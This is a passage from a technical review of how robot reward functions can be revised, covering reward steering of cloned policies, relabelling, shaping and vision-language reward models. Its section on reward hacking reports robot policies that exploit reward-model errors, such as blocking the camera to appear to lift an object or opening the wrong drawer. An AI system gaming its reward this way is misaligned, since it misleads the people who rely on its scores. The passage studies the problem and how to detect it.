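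*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search that needs no new trials. The search starts from the averaged vector and adjusts it to raise an estimate of the return computed from stored data. The estimate weights each stored state by how often the candidate policy would visit it, relative to how often it appears in the data. If a policy would pass over the laptop three times as often as the stored data did, the laptop states count three times as much. The forward and backward networks already supply these ratios, so the method trains no new network.

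The method also penalises vectors that would take the robot far from the stored data or that lie far from the starting vector. These penalties make sense because the networks' forecasts are least reliable for states the robot has never encountered, but they also prevent the search from finding behaviour that the data don't support. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent improvements on simulated benchmarks, including a humanoid, but give no results from a real robot.

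### Rewards that disappear in the average

BFM-Zero's stored states describe the robot's own body, including its height, posture and velocities, but not objects such as a table, cup or laptop. A reward for avoiding the laptop therefore could not be computed from these states, and a longer task vector would not change that. Another program would have to locate the laptop and translate the preference into commands such as a walking direction.

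A reward can also be lost even when the states contain what it measures. Suppose *B* gives the same list for a wrist at 1.00 metre and a wrist at 1.02 metres. If a person rewards the first height with 1 and the second with −1, and the two are equally common in the data, their contributions cancel and the task vector is zero, as if the person had expressed no preference. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged this limit in 2021 and suggested using longer vectors, or training *B* only on the quantities that future rewards are likely to use.

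Zheng and colleagues calculate that an exact representation needs vectors with at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A toy world with 10 states and 4 actions needs 40. A robot whose joints move continuously would need infinitely many, so a larger network alone can't solve the problem. With any shorter vector, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

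This is a worst-case result, and the rewards people actually want may be much easier. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for navigation in *Ms. Pac-Man*, whose screen images form an enormous state space. But a robot's owner cannot use the theorem to tell in advance whether a particular revision will be easy.

Zheng and colleagues identify a second difficulty, in training. The forward network predicts which states each policy will visit, but the policies choose their actions using the forward network. Each therefore changes as the other learns, and the standard convergence proof no longer applies. Their alternative, *one-step FB*, predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each reward.

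In small test problems, the one-step version converged with errors 100,000 times smaller. Across ten simulated domains, its zero-shot performance was 24 per cent better on average. However, because it improves on the old behaviour only once, it is not guaranteed to reach the best behaviour, even with perfect forecasts. Zheng and colleagues found that its policies are also a good starting point for further training, which may be the more practical use when a new reward matters enough to justify the extra training.

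### Goals that no sum of rewards describes

Some goals can't be expressed as a sum of scores for each state. Suppose a robot must choose at every moment whether to watch the left door or the right one, with no memory of its earlier choices. Its owner wants it to divide its time equally, but no pair of rewards for the two doors makes an even split score higher than every alternative. If both doors earn the same reward, always watching the left one scores just as well, and if one door earns more, watching only that door scores highest.

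Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, use a similar one-state example to show that the standard method may be unable to produce the right policy. A sum of rewards always has a best policy that makes a definite choice in each state, so ordinary training can produce only policies of that kind, but the even split requires a random choice.

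This version adds a bonus for randomness during training, and the size of the bonus depends on the length of the task vector. A vector of length zero gives completely random actions, and the actions become less random as the length approaches 1. When someone supplies a goal, such as spending equal time at both doors, the robot searches for a task vector whose policy has predicted visits that meet the goal.

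Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, a nearly optimal vector exists for every goal that is a differentiable function of how often the robot visits each state. They don't prove that the search will find it. The result is still useful for revising rewards, because a person can state a new kind of goal after training, and the robot only needs to search for a new vector, which is a short list of numbers, to pursue it.

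### Data from places the robot has not been

All these methods depend on the states the robot encountered in training. If it never crouched, neither network has learned much about crouching, and a reward for crouching will produce a poor task vector. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that with narrow data, the whole family of policies can collapse into a few similar behaviours. Their team and Li's both used recordings of human motion to prevent this. No comparable library exists for four-legged robots.

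Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a quadruped without any recordings. When the simulated robot explored by following random task vectors, its data became less varied, its performance on new rewards fell, and it dragged its feet. Adding a penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that standing still was the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

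Their remedy is to make the robot practise what it has rarely done. It chooses its next behaviour with a probability proportional to

$$(q + \epsilon)^{-\beta},$$

where *q* is an estimate of how common the behaviour is in the data so far, ε is a small constant, and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1, a behaviour that is a tenth as common is about ten times as likely to come next. Combined with the penalty on unnatural movement, this gave better results on new rewards in simulation than other ways of exploring. The resulting policies also ran on a real quadruped without further training.

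Rare behaviours are not necessarily useful, however. A quadruped has many odd postures that nobody will ever ask for, and practising them leaves less time to practise walking. Hu and colleagues limit this problem by measuring rarity only on selected parts of the state, but someone must again guess which parts future rewards will depend on.

A policy can score well in simulation and still fail on a real robot. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for behaviour such as foot slipping from BFM-Zero's training, its simulated results hardly changed, and some may have improved. But the real robot became highly unstable, because the policy placed the robot's feet less precisely and issued large motor commands that the simulator modelled badly. An engineer who checked a new task vector only in simulation could miss the same kind of failure.

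## Can a policy copied from demonstrations be steered by a new reward?

The policies in the last section can respond to a new reward because their designers trained them for a family of rewards. Most large robot policies come from behaviour cloning instead and have no reward to edit. Engineers can still steer such a policy with a reward, without changing its parameters, by choosing among the actions it proposes, guiding its denoising steps towards higher reward, or training a smaller network to work beside it. Most of these methods require training a second network, although researchers sometimes call this kind of steering training-free.

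### Sampling several actions and keeping the best

Many policies produce a different action each time they run on the same camera image. Suppose a share *p* of these actions is acceptable under the new reward, and a scoring function always recognises them. If the robot draws *n* actions independently and executes the one with the highest score, the probability that it executes an acceptable one is

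$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.2 and ten samples, this is 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single sample. With *p* = 0, it is zero however many samples the robot draws. With *p* = 0.02, ten samples give only 18 per cent, and the robot would need about 110 samples to reach 89 per cent.

The benefit is larger over a whole task. Suppose carrying an object takes ten decisions, and one bad decision ruins the attempt. With *p* = 0.2 and no steering, the robot succeeds about once in ten million attempts. With steering and ten samples per decision, it succeeds 32 per cent of the time. So a policy that has never completed a task may still be worth steering, as long as its samples sometimes include a good action for each step.

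In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) used this approach on a real arm. Their method, V-GPS, scores actions with a value function trained on about 175,000 recorded episodes. The reward was −1 at every step except the last three, where it was 0, so the value function favours actions that finish the instructed task soon. The robot drew 50 actions at a time from Octo, an openly available policy, and executed the one with the highest score. Over six tasks with 20 attempts each, its success rate rose from 24 to 44 per cent.

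The value function is small, with 25.6 million parameters, and trained for a million steps on one machine with Google's TPU chips. Drawing and scoring 50 actions raised the computing time per action from 0.075 to 0.120 seconds, still within the arm's 0.2-second control interval.

Nakamoto and colleagues also tested the two parts of the system separately in a simulated task with an eggplant and a basket. Octo alone succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and so did a version that picked one of Octo's proposals at random. The success rate was 84 per cent when the value function chose among Octo's proposals, and zero when it chose among completely random actions.

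In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) use a much larger scorer, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on eight H100 graphics processors with 20 million pairs of actions, where the better action in each pair was the one closer to the demonstrator's. The robot draws five actions from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, fits a bell curve to their movements and draws 16 candidates from the curve. This is quicker than running the large policy 16 times. However, fitting the curve, like training with squared error, can average a left-hand path and a right-hand path into one that goes over the laptop.

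On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60 per cent of 40 attempts and OpenVLA alone in 35 per cent. V-GPS succeeded in 30 per cent, only two fewer successes than OpenVLA but much less than its developers' results would suggest. RoboMonkey needs 0.65 seconds per decision on an H100, during which a cup moving at half a metre per second travels about 32 centimetres.

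Scoring can be much faster if the large model runs only once per episode. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model produces a trace of the intended movement at the start of each episode. A geometric check then compares five proposals with the trace in less than a millisecond, and the robot makes 15 decisions a second on an RTX 5090 consumer graphics card.

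Real scorers make mistakes, and drawing more samples makes the robot more likely to draw a bad action that the scorer overrates. Suppose *p* is 0.2 again, but the scorer rates 2 per cent of the bad actions above all the good ones. The robot then executes a good action 76 per cent of the time with ten samples, but only 20 per cent of the time with 100. Nakamoto and colleagues saw this effect with one version of their value function. On the eggplant task, the robot's success rate fell from 59 per cent with ten samples to 35 per cent with 100, below the unsteered policy's rate. Their main version, whose training lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions, was more robust, but its success rate also fell, from 84 per cent with 50 samples to 63 per cent with 100.

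### Pushing the denoising steps towards a lower cost

At each denoising step, a diffusion policy subtracts part of the noise *n* that its network estimates in the current action sequence *aᵏ*. Guidance adds a term to that estimate:

$$\tilde n = n_\psi(a^k, k, o) + s\, b_k \nabla_a J(a^k)$$

*J* is the cost, and its gradient ∇*J* points in the direction where the cost rises fastest. The number *s* sets the strength of the guidance, and *b* is a preset constant for each step. The policy subtracts the estimate, so the added term moves the action sequence towards a lower cost.

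Suppose the action sequence is a single number, the distance in centimetres by which the cup passes to the left of the laptop's centre. The distance is now 10, and the network estimates the noise as 2. If we ignore the other constants and the fresh noise, an ordinary step gives 10 − 2 = 8. Now suppose each centimetre farther out lowers the cost by 3, and *s* and *b* are both 1. The noise estimate becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the step gives 10 − (−1) = 11. With *s* = 2, it gives 14. The network then makes its next estimate from the new position, and usually pulls the path back towards those in the demonstrations.

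The size of the push depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in the cost leaves a planner's choice unchanged, but here it doubles the influence of the cost relative to the demonstrations. Someone who revises the weights may therefore also have to adjust *s*.

The gradient also requires a cost function that the robot can compute from its actions, but a list of joint commands doesn't directly show where the cup will end up. Inference-Time Policy Steering, which *RoboPrompt* (2026) describes as training-free, guides a diffusion policy with visual objectives. One version pulls the robot towards a point in space that a person has marked, so it doesn't need a model of how the robot's actions will affect the objects.

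*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) trains such a model. It takes the current image and a proposed action sequence, and predicts a summary of how the scene will look much later. The user supplies images of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and the guidance pulls the prediction towards the wanted outcomes and away from the unwanted ones. On a simulated desk with drawers and switches, the robot performed the chosen behaviour in 70 per cent of attempts on average, 8.7 times as often as without guidance. On a real arm with a policy published by other researchers, guidance succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time.

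Du and Song trained the model on existing recordings of people operating the desk or handling objects, so they needed no rewards. The method needs more computation at every denoising step because it calculates a gradient through the model.

A humanoid needs its actions much faster than a tabletop robot arm. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with a diffusion policy that generates the future positions of the robot's body together with its actions, so a cost can refer to those positions directly. The policy learned from demonstrations by other controllers, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to reproduce recordings of people walking.

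Liao and colleagues wrote three costs for it. One penalises the difference between the robot's velocity and a joystick command, and another penalises coming close to obstacles. The third sends the robot to a point *g*:

$$J = \sum_t \big(1 - e^{-2d}\big)\,\lVert x_t - g \rVert^2 + e^{-2d}\,\lVert v_t \rVert^2,$$

where *x* is the robot's position, *v* its velocity and *d* its distance from *g*. Two metres away, the position term has 98 per cent of the weight, so the robot walks towards the point. At 10 centimetres, the velocity term has 82 per cent, so it stops. To send the robot somewhere else, the user only has to change *g*.

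The 20 denoising steps took about 20 milliseconds in total on an RTX 4060 Mobile, a laptop graphics processor that was not on board the robot. Motion-capture cameras tracked the positions of the robot and its surroundings. The robot followed a sequence of joystick commands without falling in 80 per cent of 50 runs. It also walked to set points and avoided obstacles, but Liao and colleagues give no success rates for these tasks.

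### Training a smaller network beside the policy

Some diffusion policies add no fresh noise during denoising, so the random numbers at the start completely determine the action. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called DSRL. They train a small policy to choose the starting numbers *w* instead of drawing them at random:

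$$w = \pi_{\text{small}}(o), \qquad a = \pi_{\text{frozen}}(o, w).$$

If the robot moves the cup around the laptop when the starting numbers are negative and across it when they are positive, the small policy can learn to choose negative numbers.

The robot learns by practice which starting numbers to choose. As *OGPO* (2026) describes the procedure, the robot records each situation, the starting numbers it chose, the reward and the next situation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these records. The engineers don't need the large policy's parameters, so they could steer a commercial policy available only over the internet. Wagenmaker and colleagues report that in some cases the success rate on a real robot rose from 20 to 90 per cent in fewer than 50 attempts.

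Q-Planning, the method in *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, August 2026), trains a value function instead. It starts with the demonstrations used to train the policy, then adds the robot's own attempts. A cloned policy can't use a failed attempt, because it would learn to copy the failure. RECAP gets around this by labelling bad actions, but it retrains the policy. A value function can learn from failures as easily as from successes, because a failure is an attempt with a reward of zero throughout.

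When the robot runs, the frozen policy proposes several action chunks, and the robot executes their weighted average. The weights follow the MPPI formula given earlier, except that a chunk gets more weight for a higher estimated value instead of a lower cost. On a real two-armed robot, Giridhar and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations per task and ran five rounds of 20 attempts. Success at stacking cups rose from 40 to 65 per cent with the value function before any practice, and to 90 per cent after the five rounds. Success at sliding a card into a wallet rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and then to 80. Further imitation of the successful attempts alone reached only 55 and 30 per cent, respectively. A person had to label every attempt as a success or failure.

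The value function has about a billion parameters. In the simulated experiments, its first training took 12,000 to 45,000 steps on four H200 graphics processors, and each round of practice added only 200 steps. In one benchmark, a decision with 32 proposals took 0.40 seconds on an L40S graphics processor, well within the 0.96 seconds available. One ordinary run of the policy took longer, 0.64 seconds, because it used 10 denoising steps and the proposals used only 3. In the other benchmark, 64 proposals took 0.64 seconds and only 0.33 were available, so a moving arm would have to pause for each decision, although a simulator can wait.

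Averaging the proposals can produce a bad path when they pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Giridhar and colleagues set λ in the weighting formula to 1 and keep the values between 0 and 1, so the best proposal can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. Suppose half the proposals pass 30 centimetres to the left of the laptop's centre, with a value of 0.6, and half pass 30 centimetres to the right, with a value of 0.5. The average passes 1.5 centimetres to the left of the centre, straight over the laptop. In the paper's simulated tests, averaging still succeeded more often than executing the best proposal, 99 per cent of the time against 95, perhaps because one badly overrated proposal matters less in an average. Those tests may have contained few cases where proposals passed an obstacle on opposite sides.

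The same tests included DSRL, whose success rate fluctuated between 69 and 91 per cent. The frozen policy already succeeded 90 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement, so the result is little evidence of how DSRL would do with a weaker policy.

### When the goal changes again

With a hand-written cost, a person can raise the weight on the laptop term, and the robot will use the new weight for its next action sequence. A learned score has the old goal in its parameters, so someone has to retrain it.

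| Method | Training before use | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | Value function, from recorded episodes | A new instruction if it resembles those in the recordings, otherwise new rewards and retraining |
| RoboMonkey | Scorer, from pairs of actions | A new instruction if it resembles those in the recordings, otherwise new comparisons and retraining |
| DynaGuide | Model that predicts outcomes | New example images |
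| BeyondMimic | Diffusion policy that also predicts body positions | A new cost function |
| DSRL | Small policy, by practice | New rewards and more practice |
| Q-Planning | Value function, from demonstrations and practice | New rewards and retraining |

RoboMonkey's scorer is especially hard to redirect because it measures how closely an action resembles the demonstrator's. If every demonstrator carried cups straight across the table, the scorer will probably rate a detour around the laptop poorly, even if the person now wants one.

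Engineers could combine a learned score with a written cost. Suppose one proposal has an estimated value of 0.9 but spends 0.4 seconds above the laptop, while another has a value of 0.8 and avoids it. If the robot multiplies the time above the laptop by a weight and subtracts the result from each value, it chooses the second proposal once the weight exceeds 0.25. The learned score favours proposals that complete the task, and the person can change the written cost at any time. However, the cost covers only the proposed chunk, so like a planner with a short horizon, it misses what happens afterwards.

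### How far steering can move a policy

*Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that the policy can already generate suitable actions and only has trouble selecting them. Most of this work assumes the same. Giridhar and colleagues acknowledge that Q-Planning also depends on this assumption, since practice can only strengthen behaviour that the frozen policy sometimes proposes.

Guidance can go somewhat further because it changes the action while the policy is still generating it. Du and Song found that guidance was better than sampling at producing rare behaviours. On the real arm, it also produced a behaviour that was new to the policy, which they attribute partly to the extra experience used to train the model that predicts outcomes.

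But stronger guidance makes the network less reliable. The network learned to estimate noise in action sequences like those in its training data. If the guidance moves a sequence far from these, the estimate can be wrong, and errors accumulate because each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. The movement then becomes jerky or incoherent. DynaGuide reduces this problem with a technique from Inference-Time Policy Steering that repeats each denoising step several times before the next. This allows stronger guidance but takes longer.

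The more robust a policy is beforehand, the more guidance it tolerates. Liao and colleagues trained a second version of their humanoid policy that predicted joint angles instead of body positions. In simulation, with random pushes, it completed 72 per cent of its walks, compared with 100 per cent for the main version. Under joystick guidance, the joint-angle version failed every time. They think the guidance pushed an already fragile controller further from its training data.

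Even the main version often stayed in its current skill when guided toward a very different one. When the robot fell or something blocked it, it mostly kept still, so a person could safely set it upright. Liao and colleagues consider this safer than the erratic movements that reinforcement learning policies often make in unfamiliar situations.

Newer methods try to control how far the robot departs from the demonstrations. *RoboPrompt* turns a person's input into a rough draft of the action and lets the policy denoise that draft. The starting step is adjustable, and the more denoising the policy does, the less of the person's draft remains. *SteerAct* (2026) changes one feature inside the network and uses that feature's recent activity to determine when and how strongly to intervene. *PPGuide* (2026) describes Latent Policy Barrier, which predicts when the robot is about to enter an unfamiliar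 situation and steers it away. That makes failures less likely, but it would also steer the robot away from an unfamiliar route around the laptop, even if that were the only route.

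## What happens when the reward changes while the robot is still practising?

A robot that learns by practice builds up a store of attempts scored by its current reward, a value function fitted to those scores, and a policy trained on that value function. Editing the reward code changes none of these. If practice simply continues, the old reward can keep influencing the robot long after the code has been corrected.

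### How long an old reward lingers

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9. Each state is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If someone changes the reward to 0, each state should be worth 0, and a new estimator that started at zero would be right immediately. An estimator trained on the old reward takes longer, because the learning algorithm sets each state's value to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is also out of date. The first full backup, which updates every state once, gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the second gives 8.1. Each backup removes only a tenth of the remaining value, so the value takes 22 backups to fall below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value starts at 100 and takes 230 backups to fall by nine tenths.

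That calculation assumes that every update uses the new reward. Many algorithms instead reuse stored steps with the rewards recorded at the time. If the store holds 100,000 old steps with a reward of 1 and 10,000 new ones with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.91, and the value settles near 9.1 however many backups the algorithm makes. HIL-SERL takes half of each training batch from demonstrations, so if those kept their old rewards, the value would stay near 5 indefinitely.

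When the reward changes, the policy lags behind the value function it learns from. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how errors in a learned reward pass to the value function and then to the policy. Outdated rewards affect the policy in the same way.

One remedy is to discard the old attempts. PPO in its usual form trains only on attempts by the current policy, so the old rewards soon disappear from the data. This takes a lot of practice time on a real robot, because each hour of practice contributes to only a few updates.

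### Relabelling stored attempts

A stored attempt records both what happened and the score the old reward gave it. Changing the reward makes only the score out of date, so *relabelling* keeps the record of what happened and recomputes the score. If the log contains the cup's path, a program can recalculate the penalty for time above the laptop at every stored step without moving the arm. The value function must still be updated through backups, but these now all use the same reward.

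In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used relabelling with a reward that changed throughout practice. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, and a network learns a reward that fits the teacher's choices, using the same formula that Mehta and Losey use to compare paths. After each round of comparisons, the algorithm updates the reward network and relabels every stored step, and the robot continues practising. Earlier methods that learned from such comparisons mostly coped with the changing reward by discarding the robot's old attempts.

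Lee and colleagues tested how much relabelling helped a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Across ten runs, relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding exploration before the first question helped the robot learn faster and reach a better final result. This evidence comes from one simulated task, with a scripted teacher who always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

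Relabelling cannot supply attempts that the old reward never encouraged. If a thousand stored carries all cross the laptop, relabelling them with a higher laptop weight shows which crossing was shortest, but not what happens when the arm goes around the laptop. *PEBBLE* partly addresses this by rewarding the robot, during exploration, for reaching states far from those already stored. The log must also contain whatever the new reward depends on, such as the laptop's position.

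A further problem arises if the teacher changes their mind. *PEBBLE* relabels the robot's attempts but keeps the teacher's old comparisons, which would pull the reward network back towards the old preference. Someone would have to delete those comparisons or give them less weight.

In *Simultaneous Learning of Objective Function and Policy from Interactive Teaching*, Celemin and Kober (2019) avoid training on a changing reward by having the robot practise on the learned reward only after teaching ends. During teaching, a person corrects the policy directly during an attempt, then judges whether the attempt was better or worse than the previous one. The robot updates its reward weights using that judgement and the difference in feature totals between the two attempts. In simulation and on a real arm, practice with the learned rewards worked about as well as practice with engineered ones.

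### A change that leaves the best policy alone

Some edits to a reward make no difference to which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of *potential-based shaping*, which adds the discounted change in a function Φ of the state:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The undiscounted version appeared earlier as a reason why demonstrations can't fully determine a reward. With the discount, the intermediate values of Φ still cancel, so over *T* steps the extra terms add up to

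$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded. If the task does end, the designer can set Φ to zero at the end. In both cases, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s₀*), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

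The proof also shows that subtracting Φ(*s*) from the value of each state repairs a stored value function without any backups. The advantage of each action doesn't change, so a policy that was already optimal needs no further training.

Engineers use shaping to guide a robot before its first success. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) divide a pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. During the reaching stage, Φ rises as the gripper approaches the object, so the robot receives some reward for getting closer.

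Most everyday edits don't have this form. Raising the laptop weight changes the relative scores of two paths with the same start and end, which is the purpose of the edit. A penalty for each second, a stricter definition of success or a limit on force can also change the best policy.

Unlike shaping, a bonus for being near a drawer handle can change the best policy. Suppose the robot earns 0.1 for every step near the handle and 1 for opening the drawer, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying near the handle indefinitely yields a total discounted reward of 10, so the best policy never opens the drawer. With shaping, if the potential Φ is 1 near the handle and 0 elsewhere, the robot earns 0.99 on arriving and loses 0.01 for each further step it stays there. Rewarding movement towards the handle without penalising movement away also fails, because the robot can go back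 and forth and collect the reward each time.

### Rewards that score a video

Writing a reward for an untidy kitchen is difficult, so many recent systems use a vision-language model that takes video of the robot and scores its progress on an instruction. A person can revise such a reward by changing the instruction, but the policy still has to practise under the new scores.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one of these models on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In a successful recording, the target progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. Failed recordings have no such labels, so the model instead learns to pick the better of two videos. It also trains on videos that run partly backwards, to represent progress that the robot undoes, and on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Another system, Robo-Dopamine, predicts the relative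 progress between observations and combines these predictions into a reward, according to *ProcVLM* (2026). TOPReward asks an existing model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as its score.

Robometer was tested on ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from scenes outside the training data. Its ranking had a correlation of about 0.65 with the true order, compared with 0.50 for the better of two RoboReward models. If there were no ties, 0.65 would mean that Robometer put about 82 per cent of pairs in the right order. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 5, its larger model was off by 0.67 of a point on average and GPT-5 mini by 0.69. On recordings from one two-armed robot, however, the larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 points.

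Rewording an instruction can also change the score, even when the meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored each of 2,390 robot recordings under several instructions with the same meaning. In one example, the same video received opposite scores under "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the result, GPT-5.1 gave 30 per cent of recordings both a failing and a successful score. The two RoboReward models did so for 9 and 11 per cent. Someone who tidies up an instruction halfway through practice may therefore change the reward without meaning to.

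Accurate scores can make practice much faster. Liang and colleagues used Robometer with DSRL, which trains a small policy to choose the numbers from which a frozen policy generates its actions. On a real arm, success at a simple task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent when RoboReward provided the scores. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

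Researchers usually keep the reward model frozen during practice, as Liang and colleagues did, but they can update it between rounds. Training Robometer further on 11,000 recordings that included failures raised its ranking correlation on that kind of data from 0.44 to about 0.80. If engineers did this with a robot's own failures, the stored rewards would go out of date again. Relabelling is slower when the reward is a large model instead of a formula. Relabelling 200,000 stored steps at half a second each would take 28 hours. Scoring every tenth step and interpolating the rest would reduce this to under three hours, but might miss brief events.

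### How practice finds a reward model's mistakes

A policy improves by repeating whatever scored well, including behaviour that scored well by mistake. Repeating such behaviour is called *reward hacking*, and it can happen with a handwritten reward too. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, a two-legged robot earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. It learned to use both legs after a person made 200 comparisons.

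Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, compared reward models' progress scores with the robots' actual progress. Each robot started with random movements and learned only from the model's scores. With GPT-5 as the reward model, robots reached 50 per cent success on 7 of 40 tasks. On many of the others, they learned to produce views that GPT-5 scored highly even though the task was not done. For example, a gripper that blocked the camera's view of an object could appear to have lifted it.

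Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, reached 50 per cent success on 24 tasks. It describes what has changed in the video before giving a score, and its training included many failed attempts. When they trained it only on successful videos and reversed versions of them, robots exploited it much more often. In their review of failures, false reports of success accounted for 42 per cent of GPT-5's failures and 9 per cent of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch opening, and gave the robot too little reward to learn from. It also gives its progress score as reward at every step, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

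Rising task success doesn't rule out reward hacking. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) trained a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of several. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points these rates changed after training in simulation, and the policies' rates on a real arm, from 120 attempts per row.

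| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. Wrong-drawer failures were about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the average.

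Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. The ideal new frequency of an outcome with score *R* is proportional to

$$p_{\text{old}}\; e^{R/\lambda},$$

where *p*₍old₎ is its old frequency and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose successes make up 20 per cent of attempts and score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures make up 15 per cent and score 0.55, and the remaining failures score 0.1. With λ = 0.5, successes rise to 35 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 24 per cent. Both replace attempts that achieved very little. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though the model scores it below success.

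Engineers can therefore check for this problem before training by scoring some of the starting policy's attempts and looking for a type of failure that scores well above the attempts it could replace. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, Luo and colleagues used this test to predict which of three arrangements would cause problems. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

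The repair renders the video again with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. This is straightforward in a simulator, which stores every object's position. A robot practising in a real kitchen would need a reliable way to edit its camera images.

### Letting a language model rewrite the reward code

A planner can immediately use the language-written cost functions described earlier. In Eureka (2023), the reward code goes to a reinforcement-learning algorithm instead. A language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model uses the results to write a better one. This automates the revision, but each new reward function requires another training run.

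*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model to evaluate the trained robot. GPT-4o first breaks the task into a graph of stages and writes reward code for the stages that require learning. After training, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a video of the result and statistics on each reward term to describe what went wrong. GPT-4o then adds or removes terms and adjusts their weights. On four simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 93.73 per cent of the time on average, more often than policies trained on expert-written rewards.

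Gemini evaluates only finished policies, so the robot can't exploit Gemini's mistakes at every step of practice, as it can with errors in a progress score. Gemini may still approve a failed attempt or misidentify the cause of a failure, and the next training run would then optimise the wrong correction.

Yao and colleagues train for a million steps on each stage that requires learning. Liang and colleagues' real arm took up to 45 minutes for 10,000 steps, and at that rate a million would take about 75 hours. Engineers could shorten the next run by starting from the previous policy and relabelling its stored attempts with the new reward. Relabelling takes little computation when the reward is code. But if the language model rewrote the reward because the robot had learned to hover beside the drawer, most of the stored attempts would show hovering, and the robot would still need new practice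 to learn to open the drawer.

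## What limits reward revision on a working robot?

Even when a new reward is correct and the robot can act on it without more practice, the revision can come too late to save the laptop, or the next person who brushes against the arm can undo it. A revision can also unintentionally remove a protection, and the manufacturer will not have tested the new reward.

### From the error to the new motion

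In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how long each stage takes between an event in front of a real robot and the robot's response. The middle column of the table gives their figures for a vision-language-action model that reacts to a camera image. The right-hand column is an estimate of how soon an arm could respond to a push. It combines their figures for joint sensors and motors with a planner that needs 0.1 seconds, as in the cup example.

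| Stage | Camera and policy (ms) | Joint sensors and planner (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches the computer | 50.5 | 26.4 |
| Computer chooses a movement | 61.6 | 100 |
| Arm begins to follow the command | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Total | 127.4 | 141.7 |

At half a metre per second, the cup travels 6 or 7 centimetres in that time. The totals exclude network transfer and queues. Wu and colleagues also cut the model's computing time from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds by using two denoising steps instead of ten. This makes the model 2.8 times faster but shortens the delay across the whole chain by only 31 per cent, because the camera and motor delays don't change.

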